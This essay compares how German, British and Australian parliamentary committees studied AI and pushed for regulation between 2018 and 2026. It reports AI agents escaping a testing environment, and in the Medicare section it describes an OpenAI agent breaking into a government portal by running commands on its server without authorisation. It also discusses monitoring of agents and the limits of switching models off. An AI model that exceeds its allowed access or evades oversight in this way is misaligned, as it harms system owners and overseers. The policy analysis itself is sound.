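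Language models met the commission's own condition of being realistic within a few years, and GPT-3 appeared five months before the final report. The division into project groups probably did more harm than the definition. Each group studied AI in one area of life, and the general part of the report dealt with shared topics such as data, law and ethics. The Bundestag's summary does not mention general-purpose models. The media group came closest, with work on deepfakes, social bots and programs that write news articles. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, thought the commission had no convincing answers even on those topics.

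The forecast about human-level AI seems to have held up poorly, given that models could complete 12-hour software tasks by early 2026. The commission's judgement was common in 2020 and may have been a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it was a poor reason to leave the subject out. A commission that will dissolve within months cannot return to an unlikely possibility when it starts to look likely, so it would have made sense to assign a few of the 38 members to think it through.

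### The atmosphere commission

The Bundestag voted for the atmosphere commission in October and November 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The commission studied ozone, the greenhouse effect and tropical forests. The Bundestag's *Erster Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Vorsorge zum Schutz der Erdatmosphäre* (1988) names Bernd Schmidbauer of the governing CDU as the commission's chair and Liesel Hartenstein of the opposition Social Democrats (SPD) as his deputy. That first report came out after about a year. A report on tropical forests followed in spring 1990 and the main study of climate and energy that autumn.

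Germany set its first national emissions target on 13 June 1990, when Helmut Kohl's cabinet told a group of ministries to draw up proposals for cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25% from their 1987 level by 2005.

The best evidence for the commission's influence is in papers that the federal government sent to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1992). They include the cabinet decision, in which Kohl's ministers described the commission's findings as one essential basis for their deliberations. That description alone is weak evidence, because one of their own MPs chaired the commission and they had reason to be polite about it. But the environment ministry also paid a research institute to compare the commission's proposals with the government's programme, which suggests that officials took the proposals seriously. In September 1991 the Bundestag welcomed the government's use of the recommendations,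 especially those on energy efficiency.

The cabinet chose its 25% target before the commission had published what Voß, an energy researcher in Stuttgart, called its comprehensive climate studies, and the commission then asked for a 30% cut. Ministers therefore can't have copied the number from the final report. But they had the first report, and their own party's MPs on the commission could tell them what it was learning, a channel that a panel of outside experts doesn't have.

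The target had other influences too. Kohl had promised action on greenhouse gases at a summit of the leading industrial nations in Paris in July 1989, and the cabinet cited that promise. The federal environment agency says its own research helped lay the groundwork for the target (Umweltbundesamt's *Climate goals in Germany*). The commission seems to deserve a substantial part of the credit, but not all of it.

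### Agreement on a goal

The parties did agree on the target. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, reports that the target had widespread approval in Germany and that a unanimous vote confirmed it. The SPD and the Greens kept the target when they replaced Kohl's government in 1998, the strongest sign that the agreement did not depend on who was in power.

They agreed much less about how to reach it. The SPD had wanted to give up nuclear power since the Chernobyl accident of 1986, while Kohl's cabinet counted on it to hold emissions down. The Bundestag's 1991 resolution partly avoided this dispute by relying on energy efficiency, which nobody opposed. Efficiency would provide about 20 percentage points of a planned 30% cut, with the rest coming from renewable energy and fuller use of existing nuclear plants. Four years later the governing parties and the SPD again tabled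 separate motions on climate, which the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (1995) dealt with together.

Emissions fell at first, from 1,068 million tonnes in 1987 to 911 million in 1993, according to United Nations figures. But they fell by nearly half in the former East Germany, where much of the old industry had closed after reunification. Germany missed the target in 2005. The commission helped MPs settle on a goal, but that was not enough to make later governments meet it.

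The new Bundestag did, however, continue the study, setting up a second commission on the atmosphere in April 1991, about four months after the first had ended. The Bundestag's *Klimaänderung gefährdet globale Entwicklung* (1992) lists Klaus Lippold, a CDU member of the first commission, as chair and Hartenstein again as deputy chair. Study commissions were temporary, but MPs who had learned the subject on the first one continued the work in the next parliament.

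### Speed, subject or follow-up?

| | Atmosphere commission | AI commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set up | October 1987 | June 2018 |
| First published results | November 1988 (13 months) | December 2019 (18 months) |
| Final report | October 1990 (36 months) | October 2020 (28 months) |
| Main government decision | Emissions target, June 1990 | AI strategy, November 2018, updated December 2020 |
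| Successor | New commission, April 1991 | None in the next parliament |

The AI commission took eight months less than the atmosphere commission, so slowness alone can't explain why it achieved less. Still, some important decisions were made before it reported. The government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, less than two months after the commission began work. In April 2020, in a question published by the Bundestag (2020), MPs urged the government to put the commission's advice into practice at once, before others took steps that would be hard to reverse. That September, the governing parties set out a position on the EU's white paper in the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), and parliament adopted it nearly seven weeks before the commission reported.

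Still, the report came out almost six months before the draft of the AI Act, early enough for German ministers to use it in the negotiations. A faster commission would have understood language models even less, since a report finished in 2019 would have predated GPT-3.

The project group on work advised against detailed legislation because AI was changing too quickly and had too many uses (Bundestag, *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“*, 2020). MPs could have applied similar reasoning to their own commission and arranged for someone to revise its report.

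The AI commission's choice of subject was a more serious weakness, since it left parliament unprepared for general-purpose models. The first atmosphere commission also had gaps, but parliament gave that commission's successor time to fill them. The two cases differ most in their follow-up, because the AI commission had no successor.

The government updated its AI strategy in December 2020, about five weeks after the commission's report. The update gave more weight to sustainability, the pandemic and European cooperation, which the commission had also covered. But the government had already announced in the original strategy that it would revise it in 2020, and the OECD describes the update as a response to current developments, particularly the pandemic. The commission may have influenced the details, but there is no acknowledgement comparable to the cabinet's in 1990.

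Part of the reason may be that the AI commission had no equivalent of "25% by 2005". Its list of recommendations was so long that a government could carry out a few and ignore the rest without anyone noticing. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, praised the report as a reference work of lasting value. One of Bitkom's executives had served on the commission. The description was partly accurate, but a reference work on AI has to be updated to stay useful.

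After the 2021 election the Bundestag did not renew the commission, so when ChatGPT appeared a year later, there was no group of MPs and experts who had studied AI together for two years and could say what it changed. If the Bundestag had followed the example of 1991, a second AI commission would already have been at work for months. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records that the digital affairs committee took evidence on generative AI on 24 May 2023. An ordinary committee can arrange such a hearing in weeks, which a study commission would struggle to do, but the experts come only for an afternoon and cannot vote on the committee's conclusions.

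German state parliaments still use study commissions. North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament has one on AI in government, which heard evidence on computing infrastructure in March 2026 (*Unverhältnismäßige KI* (2026)). It too will end when the parliament's term runs out in 2027.

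## UK select committees on AI, 2023 to 2026

Ordinary committees have done most of the British parliament's work on AI. Between August 2023 and November 2026, four of them reported on how the country should govern it. The last of these questioned Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in one afternoon in October 2026 and published its report five weeks later. The government still had no AI bill when the committee called for a regulator that could halt the training of a dangerous model.

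### Power over people who are in the country

A Commons select committee usually has about 11 members, none of them ministers, and the parties share the seats roughly in proportion to how many MPs they have. Most committees follow the work of one department and choose their own inquiries within that field. They invite written evidence from anyone, question witnesses in public and try to agree on a report, because ministers can more easily dismiss one that divides the committee along party lines. The government normally replies within about two months, but it doesn't have to accept any of the recommendations.

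A select committee can order people to attend or to hand over documents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, can do the same, according to its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Anyone who refuses is in contempt of Parliament, but the Commons has not fined anybody since 1666 or imprisoned anybody since 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the EU, refused to give evidence to an inquiry into disinformation. MPs formally admonished him in April 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

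The power is weaker still against foreign companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before the same inquiry and sent colleagues instead, and Parliament could not compel him to come from California. The MPs did get internal Facebook documents from the founder of a small American software company, who had obtained them through a lawsuit. He was visiting London, and he eventually handed them over after a parliamentary officer went to his hotel. A committee that wanted to know about an unreleased AI model could likewise compel only witnesses and documents that were in Britain.

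Nobody can sue witnesses in a British court over what they tell a committee. This protection matters to former employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, though an American court might not recognise it.

### The promise to let government test models

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August, five months after the government's white paper. Its inquiry had opened in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The MPs set out twelve challenges, including bias, copyright and existential risk, and asked for a tightly focused AI bill in the autumn 2023 King's Speech. They warned that without one, a law was unlikely before late 2025. The speech did not include the bill, and no such law had passed by late 2025.

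Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the AI Safety Summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine leading developers had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said the tests shouldn't be left to the companies because they didn't know enough about the worst threats to national security and competition would push them to release models early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious rival at the time. Clifford's reasons are good arguments for making government testing a legal requirement, but the agreement was voluntary.

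By spring 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried by suggestions that the new AI Safety Institute lacked access to some developers' models. Its final report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), appeared on 28 May, six days after the prime minister called an election. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reason, according to its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. This would have cost almost nothing and needed no new law. The committee also considered an extra £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient".

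The MPs had become more cautious about legislation since 2023. They now supported relying on existing regulators, and asked only that ministers be ready to legislate if those regulators turned out to lack the necessary powers. Labour ministers, whose own promised bill never appeared, had to respond to them.

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on 2 February, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised the government for focusing on too narrow an idea of AI safety. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said ministers should pay more attention to cyberattacks, disinformation and the use of copyrighted work without payment. It also wanted more support for British AI companies. But it did not rule out a catastrophe, and it noted that nobody had reliable early warning signs of one. It therefore called for mandatory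 safety tests for high-risk models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

Four days later, the government accepted in its response on the white paper that mandatory measures would eventually be needed, but it had probably settled that text before it saw the peers' report. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November, after a different party had taken power. In Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024), one speaker asks ministers to promise to deter bad behaviour by big technology companies, "not defer to it".

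### Fourteen months on human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It focused mainly on harm AI was already causing. Its examples included sexual deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disadvantage ethnic minorities, and systems that wrongly single out workers for discipline.

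British law mostly holds the organisation that uses the AI responsible for such harms, even where the developer could have prevented them more easily. James Drayson, whose start-up Locai Labs builds on open-source models, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that the situation was "the Wild West", with each company choosing its own pre-release tests.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 and asked for a law covering everyone from the developer to the final user. The law would ban some uses, require prior approval for others and leave low-risk systems largely alone, much as the EU's AI Act does. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

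In October 2025, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation on Labour's promised bill was rumoured to have slipped into the new year, according to a UK Parliament transcript. By the time the committee reported, the UK had a new prime minister and OpenAI's agents had escaped from their testing environment. The committee admitted that no report could keep up with AI and said it might return to the subject. It was somewhat reassured that Kanishka Narayan, already a minister for AI during the inquiry, now attended cabinet.

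The government replied on 20 November, a few days past the usual two months, and defended its reliance on existing regulators. In December 2025 a minister had already told MPs that the government wanted to balance growth and safety and "remain adaptable" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### Eleven witnesses in one afternoon

The Business and Trade Committee took up AI safety through an inquiry about jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). It questioned Narayan and two other ministers for the inquiry on 8 July 2026. Later that month the government moved science and innovation into the business department, which expanded the committee's remit and lengthened its name.

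On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, inviting them to appear before it (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* inaccurately reported that MPs had "summoned" the companies. The MPs wanted to know, among other things, whether safety tests before release should be compulsory and whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents. The companies had a week to say whether they would attend.

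All four companies sent a witness on 13 October. Staying away would have looked bad, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for tougher safeguards the month before. But the companies sent policy executives, not the people who train or test the models. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government published the white paper.

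According to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the first speakers were four researchers who had left AI companies: Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving. They said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from raising concerns. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

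A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that the companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks, and that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The MPs could not check this second-hand figure. The accounts of contracts and incentives are more useful to a legislator, because a law can change contracts and incentives.

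The committee put this evidence to the companies, which disagreed about the need for law. Booth-Smith said that rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that some should be, starting with incident reporting, and that voluntary commitments were a poor long-term plan. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would say only that his company's priority was standards, and Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for each sector. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said afterwards that he had wanted to expose these differences, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

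Duff Gordon also told the MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not refuse enough requests and was not well enough aligned. He offered this as proof that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision is evidence of restraint, but OpenAI set the standard and judged its own model against it.

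Both he and Booth-Smith said their companies would act if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute showed that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, they added that they could not always switch a model off, because other firms also host it on their own computers.

The officials who spoke last made the most useful admissions. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, said that the institute did not approve or reject models and could not stop a company from releasing one the institute thought dangerous. When the MPs asked Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary, she replied that it was for the moment. The government was still relying on the kind of promise Clifford had described to the science committee three years earlier.

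The committee learned little about unreleased models that afternoon. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly that they wanted stronger safeguards, so the committee did not force that concession from them. But the MPs got four competitors to answer the same questions in front of each other, and got officials to say on the record how little power the state had.

### Ten gaps and a power to stop

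The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November, 57 days after the invitations. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

| Gap | What the committee wanted |
| --- | --- |
| Definition of unacceptable harm and risk | Limits set by ministers, who answer to Parliament |
| Access to models | Legal powers in place of the companies' consent |
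| Checks on safety claims | Independent evaluators with meaningful access |
| Training, testing and use inside the company | Enforceable controls before release as well as after |
| Safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments for high-risk systems, repeated when a system changes materially |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop | A regulator able to restrict or halt unsafe work |
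| Releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards before others can copy the model |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator to enforce it. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already in use. It would be separate from the AI Security Institute, which would continue to supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

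Under this plan, scientists would not have to settle a political question, and the institute could keep working with developers without also punishing them. But two public bodies would compete for the few people who understand frontier models.

The committee recognised that jurisdiction is a harder problem. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but an order to pause a training run in Texas would work only if the company cared enough about its British customers to comply. The regulator also could not recall an "open-weight" model, one whose developer has published it for anyone to download, and many of those come from China. For these reasons the committee also wanted an international convention, and it gave ministers three months to publish their aims for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But it insisted that seeking a global agreement must not delay safeguards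 at home.

The committee also made an economic case, calculating from OECD estimates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years and arguing that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. This was a shrewd argument to make to a government that had put growth first. Seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour MPs, which meant that much of the pressure came from the prime minister's own party.

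### What repetition achieved

Select committees can return to a subject much faster than a government can appoint a new commission. No other body described so far went from its first step to a full report in 57 days, although the business committee had been taking evidence on AI and the economy since at least April. MPs did not always need a report. On 4 September the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan about the escaped OpenAI agents and other matters (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

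The committees' demands also grew stronger with repetition, though not steadily. In 2023 MPs asked for a narrow bill, and in 2024 they asked only that ministers be ready to legislate. By late 2026 two committees, one concerned about human rights and the other about loss of control and misuse, had separately asked for a law and a regulator.

The committees did not all want the same thing. In January 2026 the chair of the human rights inquiry listed five other committees that were looking at some part of AI, from online misogyny to copyright. One of them, the Treasury Committee, criticised a "wait and see" approach in finance that month, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*. But it wanted stress tests and guidance from the existing financial regulators. A minister who did not want a new AI regulator could find support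 in the Treasury Committee's report and in the science committee's 2024 report.

People who think that committees matter usually argue that their reports slowly set the agenda, by making ideas familiar and forcing ministers to explain why they reject them. Andy Burnham's comments on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other committees, give this view some support. He set out four aims for an international agreement, including swift reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The business committee had asked for both twelve days earlier.

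But Burnham had other reasons to act. That weekend he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also dealing with a cyberattack on the benefits department in which, he said, the attackers had used AI tools. Some leading AI companies were also asking for rules. It is impossible to say how much the committees added to these pressures, and Burnham might well have chosen the same aims without them.

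The opposing view is that ministers can ignore a committee as long as they control the parliamentary timetable. A select committee cannot introduce a government bill, and a backbencher's own bill rarely becomes law without ministers' help, as Enoch Powell's supporters found in 1985. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in 2026, as the latest in a series of such bills on AI.

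The record on legislation supports the sceptics. More than three years after MPs first asked for an AI bill, ministers had not introduced one, and Burnham still wanted international principles first. The business committee had warned against waiting for such principles before legislating.

Committees may have more influence over smaller decisions, such as what a regulator publishes or what officials will admit in public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has left its inquiry open so that it can track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Ministers should reply to the inquiry's first report by mid-January 2027.

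## Australia, 2024 to 2026: several inquiries into AI in one country

Australia's federal parliament set up two committees on AI. The Senate created the first in March 2024. Ministers took 16 months to reply to its final report, and by then they had dropped their plans for a dedicated AI law. Both houses created the second, a joint committee, in August 2026. Less than three months later, the government announced mandatory safety rules for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. British committees had asked for much the same thing without getting it. The joint committee may not deserve much of the credit, because the prime minister had promised AI legislation before it existed, and in September the government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

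### Sixteen months for a reply

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee's *Terms of Reference* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) were a single sentence about the "opportunities and impacts" of the uptake of AI in Australia. The committee published an interim report, mainly about elections, in October and its final report in November.

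The senators' main recommendation was a law on high-risk uses of AI throughout the economy. They wanted it to list large language models as high-risk, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. This would have covered the models that the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act missed, but crudely, because it would have put small and frontier models in the same category. The committee chose the law from the options in a paper that ministers had already published on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI.

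The committee got few answers from the companies and complained of their "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The senators also disagreed among themselves. McGrath and Reynolds's *Dissenting report* set out the view of the Coalition, the conservative opposition, that rules on AI should protect security and democratic institutions without hindering the economic opportunities AI offers. Senator David Pocock, an independent, recommended an AI safety institute, on which neither major party took a position, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025). The government later founded one. Pocock may have helped, but Australia had already promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create an institute, and campaigners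 were pointing out that it was the only signatory that had not done so.

Other committees examined parts of the subject. In early 2025 a House of Representatives committee made 21 recommendations on technology at work, including a ban on AI making final decisions about staff without human oversight (IDM's *AI in the Workplace*).

On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that abandoned the mandatory guardrails (Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan*). Ministers would update existing laws and rely on the new institute for advice. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, supported looking for gaps in the law before writing new rules. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the government's approach to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text (IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National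 Plan*). Six months later, an AI agent's actions on a government website illustrated her concern.

The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026. It grouped the recommendations under seven themes instead of accepting or rejecting each one, so readers have to infer that it rejected the main one. It wrote that established laws would remain the foundation and that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". On AI's effect on jobs, it cited a study based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. A reply that takes 16 months is likely to rely on outdated evidence, whatever the government's position on regulation.

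### The promise in July

The government changed course fifteen weeks after that reply, on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards with the force of law. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that a new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards and that he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

Most of the details Albanese gave were about data centres and copyright. Owners of large data centres would have to pay for new power supply and limit their water use, and writers and musicians would get stronger protection against companies that train AI on their work. He did not say who else would have to follow the standards, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, by the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). He had promised a law, but not yet a regulator for frontier AI.

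The joint committee, which the Coalition had asked for, came five weeks later, on 20 August. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges" and that parliament had to develop a national response to them. The government agreed to support the idea. Labor's Jo Briskey chaired the 12-member committee, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was her deputy. It took submissions until 14 September and had to report by 30 November.

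### An agent in the Medicare portal

When parliament created the joint committee, hardly anyone in Australia knew that an AI agent had already broken into a government website in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

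The portal let anyone request aggregated figures through a public reporting page. The agent found that it could use that page to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Ministers called the direct impact minor, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

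On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the time was spent.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
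| 19 September, roughly | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 5 |

Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took to tell his government about the breach, and the company apologised. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs, after its agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face and other companies. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54. To shorten the 54, companies would have to monitor their agents while they run. The government did not detect the breach either, and its staff took a day and a half to open OpenAI's email.

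The documents also seem at odds with an early reassurance from the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. In September he said that the agent's dealings with three other government sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Few people would call it normal for an agent to look for unpublished data, even if it fails and does no damage.

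In October the joint committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical contacts. He called this "not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He said OpenAI now monitored training runs as they happened and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He also supported compulsory disclosure. Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

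These answers were fuller than those the senators had received in 2024, probably more because of the breach than because of the committee's powers. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, but like British ones they would struggle to enforce a summons in California. The members also could not check what Orr told them about Anthropic's search.

### Eighteen recommendations from officials

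The government also ordered a rapid review of the breach, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after Albanese disclosed the incident, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

The officials wanted ministers to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of AI systems that misbehave or carry out cyberattacks, and suggested protecting companies that report near misses. They went further on criminal law than any of the British inquiries. They proposed looking at penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation and at a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent (Information Age).

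Such an offence would address a gap, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Boston 25 News reported that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

Officials who investigate their own government can see its computer systems, work fast and make recommendations that ministers find easy to accept, but outsiders have to trust them. The review examined why Australia's cybersecurity protections missed an intruder for 12 weeks. Marles said it made clear that those protections were "really good". The government withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so nobody outside government can tell whether Marles's summary is fair.

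### The letter and the announcement

Also on 10 November, Albanese and three other ministers announced mandatory safety and security rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in London recommended the same division of labour eight days later.

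Ministers described the plan as "aligned with" the advice in the joint committee's 12 October letter to Albanese. The law firm Piper Alderman compared the announcement with the letter and found that each of the six duties announced reflected one of the letter's recommendations (*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, relaying ABC News reporting, gives more of the letter's contents.

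| Subject | Committee's letter, 12 October | Government's announcement, 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | Independent safety audits by experts with access to company systems | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Track them and report promptly, with clear deadlines | Report "rapidly", no deadline given yet |
| Serious risks | Report them to government, and monitor the risk of biological weapons | Identify and manage them |
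| Security controls, published safety plans, updated rules | Recommended in some form | Required |
| Protection for companies that report | Expand it | Not mentioned, though ministers accepted similar advice from the rapid review |
| Early access to new models for the signals intelligence agency | A condition of training frontier models in Australia | Not among the six duties |
| Copyright | Review the rules and preserve creators' right to payment | Not mentioned |
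| New regulator | Not in ABC's account | Yes |

The overlap is close on safety. In November the government left out copyright and early access for the intelligence agency, but it had said the legislation would cover other areas too, so leaving them out did not mean it had rejected them.

Much depends on the drafting, because ministers have not said which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk, or how large the penalties will be. They did specify security controls at every stage of development. A rule that covered only products on sale in Australia would have missed the agent in the Medicare portal, which was an internal prototype. The government can threaten OpenAI with penalties because OpenAI does business in the country, but it would have much less leverage over a foreign developer that did not.

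When Albanese called Australia a "first mover", the EU's rules for general-purpose models had already applied for more than a year and California had passed SB 53. The claim is stronger for outside evaluation, which California's legislators dropped from their bill, but only if Australia's parliament does not drop it too.

### What changed the government's mind

The decision to legislate dates from July, before the joint committee existed and apparently before even OpenAI had found the Medicare breach, so neither can have caused it.

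Albanese's explanation was that companies need a "social licence", meaning that the public has to put up with them. He said in November that this had been the point of the July plan, and that the American midterm elections had since shown what happens without it. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) noted that many Australians disliked the power-hungry data centres and worried about copyright. Albanese's explanation fits the July speech better than any explanation based on safety. Dependence on foreign companies may also have mattered. In June, American export controls had cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, and Albanese warned in his speech against handing national sovereignty to foreign monopolies.

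The Senate committee's 2024 report is a weaker candidate. It recommended a law, and the government eventually promised one. But as late as April, ministers had considered the report's advice and declined to follow it, and the July plan started from subjects that were a small part of the report.

Between July and November the plan gained a safety regulator, compulsory reporting and independent evaluation, probably mainly because of the breach. The breach gave ministers an example that every voter could understand, and Albanese presented the regulator as a response to it. The officials' review could explain the emphasis on reporting. The joint committee's letter matches the full list of duties better than the published accounts of the review do. But the government was already writing AI bills when it announced the regulator, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers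 to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026). Its officials could also have found most of the six duties in the laws of Europe and California, and the committee's Labor chair may have known what her government was likely to accept.

The committee's clearer contribution was political. In 2024 the Coalition's senators dissented from a report that recommended an AI law, but in October 2026 a senior Coalition senator signed a letter asking for independent audits of AI companies. Opposition support for the advice considerably helps a government that wants to pass a bill in 2027 and have it survive the next change of government, and a panel of officials could not have provided that support.

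### A hundred days

Critics thought the joint committee was a sham. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp, complained that people had only 16 working days to make submissions on 14 terms of reference, and that Labor and the Coalition dominated the membership, with Kate Chaney the only independent. It also said the two parties had very likely already decided on the findings.

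The complaint about time is fair. A large company can produce a submission in three weeks because its lawyers and lobbyists already follow the subject, but a small charity or a local group that objects to a data centre may not be able to. New Zealand's royal commission on genetic modification held public meetings across the country, while Australia's joint committee had no time for anything similar.

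The suspicion about the findings is harder to support. The committee recommended several measures the government had not offered, including the expanded protection for companies that report incidents. One senator also dissented from the final report, and wanted to require AI companies to ask permission before using creators' work and to leave copyright law unchanged for three years. However, the two main parties agreed on the broad direction from the beginning, and a committee with more members from outside them might have asked whether Australia should be trying to attract AI companies at all.

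The argument for haste is that ministers already planned to introduce legislation in early 2027, so a committee that reported in the middle of that year would have been commenting on a bill that parliament had passed or was about to pass. The Senate committee of 2024 took eight months and produced a more considered report, but waited 16 months for an answer that rejected its main advice. The joint committee sent a letter after 53 days, while its views could still make a difference. The American security commission had likewise sent Congress early recommendations.

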